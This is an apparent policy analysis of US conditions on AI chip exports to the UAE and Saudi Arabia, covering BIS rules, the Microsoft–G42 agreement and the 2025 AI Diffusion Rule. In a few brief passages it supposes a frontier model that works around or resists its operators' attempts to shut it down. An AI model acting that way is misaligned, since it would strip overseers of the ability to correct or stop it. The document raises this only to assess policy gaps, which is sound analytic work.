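# US conditions on AI chip access for the UAE and Saudi Arabia: frontier AI risk or diversion to China?

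## What are chip-access conditions, and what would count as addressing frontier AI risk?

Chip-access conditions are the terms on which the United States lets foreign companies and governments obtain advanced AI chips. In the Gulf, they govern the supply of processors from Nvidia and its rivals to data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The conditions appear in published US regulations, individual export licences, agreements between governments, and one agreement between two companies. US officials have usually explained them as a way to keep chips from China. Whether they also reduce frontier AI risk is a separate question. Frontier AI risk means the risk of severe harm from the most capable AI models, through misuse, theft of the model, or the model acting outside human control.

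### Why chips, and why a licence

AI developers use advanced chips to train a model, a long computation that fixes the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), and then to run the finished model for users. The largest training sites need enormous numbers of chips. Elon Musk's Colossus cluster in Tennessee held about 200,000 in mid-2025, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, an analysis of the deals that President Trump had just announced. Washington could set terms because China could not offer the Gulf a substitute on that scale. Just Security put Chinese output of Huawei's main AI chip at about 200,000 for all of 2024, and the first planned deployment of Huawei AI chips abroad, in Malaysia, at 3,000. These figures are now old.

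The US government sets chip-access conditions through export licences, which give exporters permission to send controlled items abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. An exporter names the buyer and intended use in its application, and BIS refuses it, approves it, or approves it with conditions. BIS also publishes a review policy for each group of destinations, so applicants know whether to expect approval, denial or a case-by-case decision. After the chips arrive, sending them to another country or transferring them to someone else in the same country can also require permission. This continuing control lets the government make demands, such as reports, inspections or limits on who may use the chips.

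### How the Gulf came under the chip rules

The first controls on AI chips applied to China, not the Gulf. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), published on 13 October, created control categories for high-performance chips and for computers containing them, and required a licence to send either to China. The bureau justified the controls by saying that China was using advanced computing to design weapons, including nuclear ones, to speed up military decisions and to monitor its own citizens. Most licence applications would face a presumption of denial.

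Nvidia disclosed in a quarterly filing in late August 2023 that the US government had sent it a letter imposing a further licence requirement on some of its A100 and H100 chips, then its leading AI products. The requirement covered certain customers and regions, "including some countries in the Middle East", according to Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia's sales of AI chips to some countries*. AMD received a similar letter, The Jakarta Post's *US curbs AI chip exports from Nvidia AMD* (2023) reported. Nvidia did not name the countries, and Arab News' *US curbs AI chip exports from Nvidia to some Middle East countries* said it was not clear what risk exports to the region posed.

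The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its reason two months later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which was published on 25 October 2023 and took effect on 17 November. The rule extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to every country in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in the favoured groups A:5 or A:6. D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 covers those that raise missile proliferation concerns, and D:5 covers those under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS said it extended the requirement because it was concerned about diversion from these countries to China and Macau. Mondaq's list of affected countries includes all six Gulf monarchies: Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced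 Computing Controls* pointed out that the UAE was included because it was in D:4, the missile proliferation group.

On paper, the rule was much milder for the Gulf than for China. For destinations outside Country Group D:5 and Macau, BIS set a presumption of approval, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Exporters had to apply for a licence and could expect to get it, although Just Security later called the result a ban on chip exports to the Middle East. It is harder to know how BIS handled Gulf applications in 2023 and 2024, because it does not publish its licence decisions.

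By late 2026 the licence requirement covered about 40 countries, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from the D groups to A:5, but still required a licence to send advanced chips to any recipient there except approved entities, which the July rule names. BIS made no such change for Saudi Arabia.

### The Gulf companies

G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI group with interests ranging from data centres to a national genomics project. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a member of the royal family, according to *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*, a November 2025 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* describes the company as under his control. Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024,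 and Microsoft's president joined G42's board. BIS lists both G42 and its cloud-computing subsidiary, Core42, as approved entities.

Just Security describes MGX as the UAE's technology investment arm. BIS has not made it an approved entity, but announced in July 2026 that it intends to look favourably on licence applications involving the fund. Humain is the Saudi counterpart to G42. It is backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, and was only six months old when the Commerce Department approved chip sales to both companies, according to Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales to Middle East A.I. Giants* (2025).

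Ownership matters here because in both countries the buyer of the chips is very close to the host state, the government on whose territory the data centre stands. A condition that relies on that government to police the buyer therefore lacks an independent enforcer.

### Four dangers

Diversion means controlled chips, or their computing power, reaching a party the US did not approve. One method is transshipment, or physically re-exporting the chips through a third country. This is a particular concern in the UAE because so much of the region's trade passes through it. In its July 2026 Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, BIS wrote that it keeps an export control officer there and works with Emirati authorities to stop illicit procurement networks from exploiting the country's logistics links. Another method is remote access. A Chinese company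 could rent time on chips in Abu Dhabi over a network, so that only data crosses the border. BIS warned in 2023 that Chinese firms might set up cloud servers in other countries to continue training AI models.

Model weights can be stolen without any chips being diverted. Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* (2025) described a one-gigawatt cluster, Stargate UAE, that G42 is building for OpenAI. If OpenAI runs its best models there, their weights will be stored on machines in Abu Dhabi, and anyone who copies them can run the models elsewhere without OpenAI's safeguards. The thief might work for China, but might equally work for Russia, a criminal gang, a rival company or the host state, or be an employee with access. Just Security noted that companies might fear commercial espionage on a shared campus. Weight security should cover all of these attackers.

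An approved user can do harm with AI chips without diverting them to anyone. UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, have been approved entities since July 2026, and one of them could, hypothetically, use its chips to track dissidents or to run a model that plans cyberattacks. BIS cited surveillance of citizens as one of its grounds for cutting off China in 2022. It did specify that approval leaves its older restrictions on particular end uses and end users in force. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* quotes a press release in which BIS also credited the UAE with a commitment to preventing "diversion and misuse" of US technology. But "misuse" in an export-control notice may mean a drone part reaching the wrong user as easily as a dangerous request to an AI model.

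The remaining risk comes from models whose own capabilities could be catastrophic. Humain plans a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia for xAI, Musk's AI company. If xAI trained a model there that could walk an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, or one that worked around its operators' attempts to shut it down, the danger would come from what the model could do, with or without human direction. That danger would exist even if the chips stayed in the approved country with their approved user and the weights were secure. Frontier training in the Gulf is plausible. Just Security quotes an unnamed administration official as saying that the most powerful training site of 2029 could be in the UAE.

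Lawfare lists diversion to China, theft of American intellectual property, and misuse of advanced models as the risks in the Gulf deals, but not loss of control. BIS also left loss of control out of the reasons for its 2023 rule, which treats AI models as dangerous because they could help China's armed forces overtake those of the United States and its allies. On that view, the danger depends on who holds the model. Frontier AI risk consists of theft, harmful use and catastrophic capability, and the risk from catastrophic capability depends very little on the holder's nationality. Diversion can add to that risk, since a Chinese laboratory with more chips could train a more dangerous model, but that link needs a separate argument.

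### Four questions for every condition

Officials and companies tend to describe all of these conditions with one word, security. Four questions pull the meanings apart:

1. What does the condition protect: the chip, its computing power, the model's weights, or the model's behaviour?
2. Against whom does it protect them?
3. From what level of capability does it apply?
4. Who checks compliance, and what can they do about a breach?

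A condition that tracks frontier AI risk has to become stricter as models become more capable, so somebody has to measure the models. US chip rules measure computing power, in total processing performance (TPP). Since November 2026, for example, BIS has required a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP in total, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A cluster far above this hardware threshold may be used to forecast the weather, while a stolen model with dangerous abilities may run on a cluster well below it.

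Possible answers to the fourth question range from self-certification by the company, to checks by the host state or BIS, to audits by an independent party with a right of entry. A condition that nobody outside the company can verify may still do some good, but it deserves less credit.

A quick way to sort the conditions is to ask what each would do if China had no interest in Gulf chips. If a condition would still make theft of model weights, harmful use or loss of control over a model less likely, it addresses frontier AI risk, at least in part. If it would serve no purpose, it addresses diversion. Some conditions fall in between. For example, an identity check meant to catch a data centre's Chinese tenants may also catch criminal ones.

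The first condition to consider is a ban on Huawei equipment. G42 promised to divest from Huawei before the Microsoft investment, and Humain has publicly vowed not to buy Huawei equipment, according to NDTV Profit. Such a ban protects the chips, and the data passing between them, from hidden access that Huawei might build in for itself or the Chinese government. It has no capability threshold, so it applies in the same way to a customer-service chatbot and to a model that can design pathogens. An inspector could check compliance by examining the equipment racks, though who does so is not public. The ban closes one route by which a Chinese agency might steal model weights, so it deserves some credit for addressing frontier AI risk. But it would not hinder a Russian intelligence officer or a dishonest engineer working on American routers, and it does nothing about dangerous requests that paying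 customers type into a model.

A rule could require operators to store model weights under strict access control, with encryption, access for only a few named staff, and a log of every attempt to copy them. This rule passes the imaginary test easily because it protects the weights against anybody. The host state is the hard case. Just Security raised the possibility that a Gulf government might one day try to seize the chips, and access controls are a weak defence against a government that can take the building by force. Whether the rule accounts for capability depends on how it is drafted. A uniform standard might stop a criminal gang but not an intelligence service, and that gap matters little unless the model is strong. Auditors can check compliance by reading the logs and staging mock break-ins, provided that the rule gives them access. Even a perfect version would leave two of the dangers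 unaddressed, because a customer can misuse a model through its ordinary interface and a model can behave dangerously while its weights are secure. Nor would the rule stop diversion of computing power, since a Chinese firm could rent the same chips to train its own model without breaking it.

US regulation briefly included a control on model weights themselves, in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it removed the control in November 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

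### What anyone outside can read

Anyone can read the 2022 and 2023 rules and both 2026 rules in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Much less is public about the other arrangements. Microsoft and G42 have not published their 2024 assurance agreement, under which each company gives security assurances to its home government, and the US government was not formally a party to it. The export licences are not public either. When the Commerce Department approved the sales to G42 and Humain in November 2025, it referred to "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the people who described the approvals to Bloomberg declined to specify the security conditions. Microsoft's president said his own company's licences carried "very strict conditions". G42 points to its own compliance framework, the Regulated Technology Environment, which Khaleej Times describes as approved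 under BIS guidelines.

The governments have not published their full terms either. In 2025, Just Security noted that the administration had not disclosed how much say Washington would keep over the use of the chips, what physical and cyber security it would require, who could use the data centres remotely, or what penalties would follow a violation.

A safeguard missing from the public rules may exist in a licence, so an outsider can claim only that no published condition covers a given danger. An official's assurance that terms are strict is no evidence about weight security or model behaviour, because it could refer only to terms against diversion. The July 2026 rule narrows the uncertainty somewhat for the UAE. An approved entity needs no licence for new chips, so any unpublished safeguard on those chips would have to be elsewhere, such as in the agreement between the governments or in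 private undertakings to BIS.

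## What did the 2024 Microsoft–G42 agreement require?

Under its 2024 agreement with Microsoft, G42 had to remove Huawei equipment from its systems, check who was using Microsoft's technology, stop Chinese firms from training AI models with it, and follow rules on responsible AI. Most of these duties address diversion, and a few address harmful use. The two companies put off deciding how to protect model weights. The text is secret, so outsiders know its terms only from Microsoft's statements and press reports.

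### How Washington pulled G42 away from China

Fortune (2023) reported that Huawei had provided G42's technology infrastructure. G42 had also invested in or worked with TikTok's owner ByteDance, the vaccine maker Sinopharm and the genomics company BGI, according to *US lawmakers raise worries about China in Microsoft deal* (Alper and Bing, 2024). US officials feared that American technology would reach Chinese companies or the Chinese government through G42. The Decoder reported that in 2023 Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, raised G42's Chinese links with Sheikh Tahnoon.

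That year G42 reached a private understanding with BIS that it would reduce its presence in China or face possible punitive measures, according to Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024). G42 then announced that it was cutting ties with its Chinese suppliers. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides" (quoted in Lim, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*, 2024).

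In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider adding G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates to the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that face special licence requirements. In his letter, Gallagher alleged that Peng ran a network of companies that supported China's military and that he had held leadership posts at a subsidiary of DarkMatter, an Emirati spyware developer (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2024).

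Peng said in February that G42 had "already divested" all its Chinese investments, according to Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence* (2024). But in July Bloomberg (2024) reported that Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over management of G42's China fund, including its stakes in ByteDance and the retailer JD.com. Sheikh Tahnoon oversees both Lunate and G42, so G42 could say it had left China while he kept control of the assets. The ByteDance stake gives Tahnoon, who chairs G42, a reason to stay on good terms with Chinese technology companies, although it doesn't transfer any chips to them.

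A more serious allegation became public in October 2025. According to Middle East Eye, the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 had passed technology to Huawei, and that China had used it to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. G42 called the claims "false and defamatory", according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025). The alleged transfer came before the Microsoft agreement, so it isn't evidence that the agreement failed. But if the report is accurate, US officials already had intelligence that G42 itself had diverted technology to China when they encouraged the deal.

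### A contract between companies

Microsoft (2024) announced on 15 April that it was investing $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024) reported that Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, had partly brokered the deal. The companies set out their security commitments in what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement.

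The agreement's name is misleading because no government is a party to it. The fullest public account is Reuters' *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*, which drew on a May 2024 interview with Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. At the time, the United States and the UAE had no direct agreement governing the transfer of sensitive technology, only the companies' own assurances. Microsoft says it consulted both governments closely on the text, but the agreement binds only G42 and not the Emirati state, so the state could order G42 to violate it without itself being in breach.

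Microsoft can impose financial penalties on G42 for breaching the agreement and enforce them through arbitration in London, Reuters reported, and could then seize G42's assets in many countries without going through the Emirati courts. It is less clear whether Microsoft would use these powers, because it is both a shareholder in G42 and its supplier. Axios pointed out that Microsoft would get much of its investment back as G42 paid for Azure. But Microsoft also needs export licences from the Commerce Department, and could lose them over a scandal at G42.

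BIS can refuse a licence or put G42 on the Entity List independently of the agreement. When Reuters asked how Raimondo would let the deal move forward, Smith called the provisions "informal" and said that with her "one knows pretty clearly whether she approves or rejects something". This arrangement depends heavily on who the commerce secretary is, and Raimondo left office in January 2025.

### The terms and what they protect

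Press reports in April 2024 described three terms besides the removal of Huawei equipment: G42 needed US permission before sharing the technology with other governments or militaries, it could not use the technology for surveillance, and Microsoft could audit its compliance. Microsoft's announcements of April 2024, September 2024 and November 2025 do not spell out any of these three terms, though the company has been more open about customer checks and responsible AI.

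No reported term takes effect or becomes stricter when a model reaches a certain level of capability, so the same duties cover a translation tool and a model that can plan a cyberattack. The table compares the terms on the other three questions: what they protect, against whom, and who checks compliance.

| Reported term | What it protects | Against whom | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove Huawei equipment | Hardware and the data passing through it | Huawei and the Chinese state | Not public, though Microsoft controls the systems that move to Azure |
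| Get US permission before sharing technology with other governments or militaries | Microsoft's technology | Any foreign government the US has not approved | The US government, if G42 asks |
| No surveillance use | People whom AI could help to monitor | G42 and its customers | Presumably Microsoft, through audits |
| Microsoft's right to audit | Nothing directly, but it can expose other breaches | G42 | Microsoft |
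| Check customers and bar Chinese firms from training models | Computing power | Chinese firms, and possibly criminals | G42, with Microsoft able to penalise it |
| Follow responsible AI policies | Model behaviour and security | Attackers and careless developers | A joint compliance committee |

Removing Huawei equipment is the easiest of these duties to verify. G42 began moving its older public cloud systems to Azure in November 2023, according to Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024). Microsoft knows what equipment is in its own data centres, but an inspector would have to check G42's remaining sites.

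The permission rule is broader because it applies to a Russian ministry as much as to a Chinese one. Even if China had no interest in the Gulf, the rule could help keep capable AI systems away from armed forces that Washington distrusts. Microsoft executives told Reuters that the two companies might take the technology to countries such as Turkey and Egypt, and they had just announced a project in Kenya. But the rule concerns other governments, so it appears not to cover the UAE's own army and security services. It also relies on G42 to disclose transfers, unless an audit finds one that it concealed.

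The surveillance ban is the only reported term aimed directly at harm by an approved user. It had a basis in earlier connections between G42 staff and DarkMatter, which a congressional aide pointed to, Alper and Bing reported. Reuters had investigated DarkMatter's cyber-espionage activities in 2019. The ban is hard to enforce against the most likely buyer of surveillance technology in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati state, because G42's chairman is that state's national security adviser. There is also no public definition of surveillance, so an outsider can't tell whether a network of traffic cameras with face recognition would count. And the ban wouldn't cover a customer who used AI for a cyberattack, or for help with a biological weapon, without surveilling anybody.

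The agreement relies heavily on Microsoft's audits. Microsoft said in September 2024 that a joint compliance committee met every quarter, the two teams reviewed progress every week, and both governments provided "support and oversight". It did not report any audit results or say what the governments received. Audits by Microsoft are better than self-certification, but they are not independent because Microsoft has a seat on G42's board.

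The agreement addresses remote access through customer checks. Microsoft executives told Reuters that G42 must follow a "know your customer" rule to establish who is using Microsoft's technology, and must not let Chinese firms use it to train AI models. US regulators had proposed a similar rule for cloud companies but had not enacted it. The reported ban covers only training, so it may not stop a Chinese firm from renting chips to run a model it has already trained elsewhere. A Chinese buyer can also conceal its identity by using a company registered in a third country.

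Microsoft said G42 also has a wider corporate policy of doing no business with anyone on the US government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines several departments' lists of restricted parties and includes people and companies of many nationalities. If the agreement does not also require this, G42 can change the policy.

The responsible AI policies come closest to addressing frontier AI risk. Microsoft said G42 was adopting Microsoft's own policies. They govern the design and use of AI applications, include safety and cybersecurity plans for training and deploying models, and set up red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A cybersecurity plan for training could protect model weights from any thief, and red teaming could make it harder for users to get dangerous answers from a model.

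Microsoft described red teaming as a way to harden systems "against probing, testing and attacks", which is different from testing whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen or would resist a shutdown. Microsoft also didn't mention any test result that would oblige G42 to hold a model back. These gaps were small in 2024, because G42's best-known model, the Arabic-English language model Jais, was far from the frontier. They grow as G42's systems run more capable models.

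The agreement also requires G42 to comply with US regulations as they evolve, Microsoft executives told Reuters. This could, in principle, make it stricter over time. If the US government adopted a rule tied to model capability, as it did for a few months with the weight controls of January 2025, G42 would have a contractual as well as a legal duty to obey it. The contractual duty would end if the government dropped the rule.

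In November 2025 Microsoft described the agreement more broadly, as a promise that both companies would "meet or exceed U.S. standards" for cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI and customer checks. The security standards matter most for preventing theft of model weights, because they protect against thieves from any country. But Microsoft did not name the standards, so outsiders cannot judge which thieves they would stop.

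### The second phase and the problem of model weights

The first phase of the deal did not give G42 the most sensitive technology. Raimondo told the New York Times that the deal did not authorise the transfer of AI models or of processors for developing AI applications, according to Alper and Bing. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that a second phase could include the export of advanced chips and model weights, but he gave no firm date. The Commerce Department would have to approve the second phase, but no US regulation restricted the export of AI models at the time, so the department could control the weights mainly through its control over the chips.

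Smith also said that the companies had not settled how to protect the weights. A computer can store weights in encrypted form but has to decrypt them to run the model, and someone with enough control over the machine may then be able to copy them. Smith estimated that promising methods for keeping weights encrypted while in use were at least a year away.

Microsoft was also considering, but had not promised, what Smith called a "vault within a vault", which would physically separate the part of a data centre that held the chips and weights and restrict who could enter. This is more relevant to frontier AI risk than most of the agreed terms, because it would hinder a Russian spy or a thief working for a rival company as much as a Chinese agent. It would offer less protection against an engineer with permission to enter, or against the host state. Smith expected the US government to eventually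 adopt a general approach to export controls on such technology, rather than one just for Microsoft and G42.

### What Congress objected to

The prospect of exporting weights alarmed two Republican committee chairmen. On 10 July 2024 Michael McCaul of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor on the China committee, wrote to Sullivan. They asked for a formal intelligence assessment of G42's ties to the Chinese Communist Party and the Chinese military before Microsoft transferred any technology, services or research. They also wrote that the second phase would need "significantly more robust national security guard rails" than the first (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024). Alper and Bing reported that, according to an aide, the lawmakers had spoken with Microsoft and expected it to export both restricted chips and model weights.

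The chairmen did not oppose the partnership outright. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party accepted in its *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (2024), published the next day, that the deal "could be very positive for America". But it worried that G42 could become a back door through which US technology reached China.

McCaul and Moolenaar also mentioned concerns about G42's work in digital surveillance, defence and biotechnology, and observed that partners as well as adversaries coveted model weights. They wanted a framework to decide "if, when, how and with whom" the United States would share weights and chips, which could have led to protections against theft by anybody. But the intelligence assessment they requested was about China, and they did not ask what the exported models could do.

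A National Security Council spokesperson gave a bland reply, saying that the administration was in regular dialogue with members of Congress and that Sullivan looked forward to more of it, Bloomberg (2024) reported. The White House had defended the deal before the letter arrived. On 24 June Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the effort to offer Microsoft as an alternative to Huawei "generally a positive development", according to Lim. So the administration and its critics were both judging the deal by its effect on China. Chhabra thought it had pushed Huawei out, but Bloomberg reported that some Pentagon officials doubted G42 would ever fully separate from China.

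Staff of the congressional China committee then visited the region from 16 to 19 July, hoping to meet senior G42 employees and Emirati officials. A congressional spokesperson said the UAE's ambassador in Washington "personally intervened" to stop the meetings, according to The Media Line's *UAE Ambassador Obstructs Meetings Between Emirati AI Firm and US Congressional Staffers*. The embassy blamed a "miscommunication", according to Inc. Arabia's *UAE Halts Meetings Between G42 and US Congressional Staffers*. The staff did not get their meetings, and no reported term of the agreement entitled them to any. Microsoft has since said that it consulted members of Congress and staff from both parties while drafting the agreement and adapted it to their suggestions, which it did not specify.

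### Safety language between the two governments

The US and UAE governments agreed to general language on AI safety in September 2024, when the UAE's president visited Washington. In the White House's *United States and United Arab Emirates Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sullivan and Sheikh Tahnoon endorsed "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and acknowledged both the technology's risks and "the vital importance of safeguards and protections" for the most advanced technologies. They also announced plans for a memorandum of understanding between the governments, with a high-level body to oversee it.

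None of this required anyone to test a model, secure its weights or keep it off the market. The two men described what their governments intended to do together and singled out bias, discrimination and fairness as research problems. They mentioned cybersecurity but set no standard for it. Sheikh Tahnoon signed as the UAE's national security adviser and would help turn these principles into obligations, but he also chaired the company those obligations would bind.

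The White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden and President Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan* (2024), issued the same day, welcomed Microsoft's investment in G42. The two presidents said that the partnership between their countries included safeguards for national security and advanced US technologies, but they did not say what the safeguards were.

### The chips arrive

The first publicly known firm rules came with an export licence. In December 2024, Axios' *Scoop* reported that the US government had approved the export of advanced AI chips to a facility in the UAE that Microsoft operates. The licence required Microsoft to keep out anyone from a Country Group D:5 country and anyone on the Entity List. These restrictions covered people physically in China, the Chinese government, and staff of any organisation headquartered there. The licence also banned using the chips to train models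 for people from D:5 countries. One source, who dated the approval to September, said that Microsoft also had to exclude people under US Treasury sanctions.

The licence was stronger than the assurance agreement in two ways. Breaking a licence condition violates US law, so the government can punish the company directly instead of waiting for Microsoft to sue its partner. The licence also covered more potential thieves than a rule about China alone would, because Group D:5 includes Russia, Iran and North Korea. But it still screened people by nationality, employer and whether they were on a list, so an Emirati or American technician whom Russia had bribed would pass every check. As in the agreement, the ban on use covered training but, as far as the sources described it, not harmful uses of a finished model.

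Microsoft said in November 2025 that its licences from the Biden administration had allowed it to build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE, and that the Trump administration had approved the equivalent of 60,400 more that September. The new chips are Nvidia GB300s, which are far more powerful than A100s, so the actual number of processors is much smaller. Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) noted that the announcement came despite President Trump's statement that Nvidia's most advanced chips would not leave the United States.

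Microsoft called the safeguards in the 2025 licences "updated and stringent" without describing them. Smith was slightly more specific in an interview for Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*, citing efforts to "meet cybersecurity and physical security" demands. Such requirements would make model weights harder to steal, so the licences may protect against theft more than their reported terms suggest, though outsiders can't tell how much more without seeing the text.

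Microsoft said it was using its chips in the UAE to provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source developers and Microsoft itself. Running a model on a chip requires loading the model's weights, so leading US developers' weights have presumably been in the country since at least 2025. Microsoft holds them in its own data centres and G42's customers receive only the models' answers, which is much safer than handing the weights to G42. But a thief who broke into a data centre would still find the weights there, and Microsoft did not say whether it had built the vault that Smith described in 2024.

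## What did the January 2025 US rule on chips and model weights demand?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last days of the Biden administration. It required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models anywhere in the world, and set out how companies would have to guard powerful models' weights in foreign data centres. It also limited how much computing power most countries could import, but let data centres exceed their country's limit if they met detailed security requirements. BIS abandoned the rule two days before most of its requirements took effect, so hardly anyone had to comply with it. The rule is still a useful comparison for the Gulf deals because its text is public and it tied access to chips to the security of powerful models.

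### The control on model weights

BIS created a control category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. A closed model is one whose developer has not published its weights, and an operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. In BIS's example of a simple network, training takes about six operations per weight for each item of data. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion items, which for a language model are mostly fragments of words. The total also included operations used for later fine-tuning and, in some cases, for training another model that had generated the data. Counting the other model's training made it harder to stay under the threshold by training a small model on a large one's output.

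The licence requirement applied to every destination. BIS would presume denial unless the recipient was based in the United States or one of 18 partners, which included Britain, Japan and Germany but not the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Companies based in those places could use a licence exception to store weights almost anywhere outside Macau and Country Group D:5, provided the building met BIS's security requirements. Microsoft could therefore have kept OpenAI's weights in its own Abu Dhabi data centre without applying for a licence, while G42 would have had to apply, with a refusal likely.

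The control also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to US export rules. If G42 had trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips, it would have needed US permission to send the weights to Egypt, or even to another Emirati company. BIS placed no new limits on customers who used a model over a network without receiving its weights.

BIS called computation a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It did not control models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. Government experts agreed that the next generation of models would make dangerous activities significantly easier. But the proxy is crude because a fixed count of operations doesn't account for better algorithms. BIS itself observed that developers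 of closed models had algorithms that got more capability out of the same amount of computation.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, were exempt. BIS knew of none above the threshold, and it judged that their benefits, including independent research on safety and cyber defence, outweighed their risks for the time being. Users could also fine-tune an open model without making it subject to the rule, as long as the extra training used fewer than 2×10^25 operations or a quarter of the operations in the original training, whichever was higher.

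Under the exemption, BIS would also not control closed models less capable than the best open one, since people have little reason to steal what they can download. This makes sense as a policy against theft, but it meant that the threshold for control would rise as open models improved. If somebody published a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, slightly less capable closed models would have become free to export. BIS promised to keep monitoring open models and consider action if the risks grew, but the rule did not set a point at which it would act.

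### Weapons, cyberattack and China

BIS opened its case with dangers that don't depend on the user's nationality. It cited an assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that AI could "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction" and "support powerful offensive cyber operations". BIS gave the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data that gives amateurs instructions and troubleshooting advice for a cheap weapon. It argued that even one theft of weights would matter because it could give a terrorist organisation permanent use of everything the model could do.

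In this argument, BIS treated China mostly as a buyer and a rival. It cited reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls, and it wanted the United States to keep its technological lead. It said the overall aim was to reduce the risk that "countries of concern", meaning Group D:5 and Macau, would obtain the most advanced models, while letting approved users benefit from them. When it announced the rule, BIS spoke of a "trusted technology ecosystem" that would keep advanced AI from foreign adversaries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

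BIS sorted recipients mainly by country, although the harms it described would be just as bad if a terrorist or a criminal caused them. It chose the 18 partners for their governments' measures against diversion and for how their firms were likely to use AI, not for how well their data centres were protected against theft. The control on model weights would still have had a purpose if China had no interest in the Gulf, because it would have made it harder for a terrorist group to steal them. The chip limits had a more mixed purpose, because BIS wanted to keep the largest training clusters in places with a low risk of "diversion or misuse", and misuse could mean harm by anyone.

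BIS did not list loss of control among the dangers. It came closest when it quoted President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, which warned of harm "even without malicious intent" where AI systems lacked sufficient protections. BIS also argued that a slower spread would give people time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights and the biggest clusters were distributed worldwide. This argument concerns frontier AI risk regardless of who holds the model. But the rule did not require developers to use the extra time, for example to test what their models could do.

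### How much computing power a data centre could have

BIS also introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, which in effect sorted countries into three tiers (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025). The 18 partners had the easiest access, and the D:5 countries and Macau remained cut off. All other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, were in a middle tier that could get limited amounts.

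Each middle-tier country could expect approval for up to 790 million TPP of chips from 2025 to 2027, and refusal beyond that amount. The main control covered chips rated at 4,800 TPP or more, so the allowance came to about 165,000 chips at that rating and far fewer of the newest ones. BIS could double the allowance if the country's government gave suitable security assurances. Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient, needed no licence. That limit is more than twice the level at which BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access starts to apply (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

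A company that wanted more chips could become a validated end user, which BIS vets in advance and then allows to receive chips without a licence for each shipment. BIS had opened this existing programme to data centres in September 2024, in a rule it published on 2 October. The Diffusion Rule split the data-centre version in two.

Universal status was for companies based in the United States or one of the 18 partners. One approval let them build anywhere outside Group D:5 and Macau. They could place at most 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country and at most 25 percent in all such countries combined. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. National status was for companies based anywhere else outside D:5 and Macau, such as G42, and covered one country at a time. A company with national status could have up to 633 million TPP installed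 in that country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027. The 2027 limit was more than six times the ordinary allowance for the whole country.

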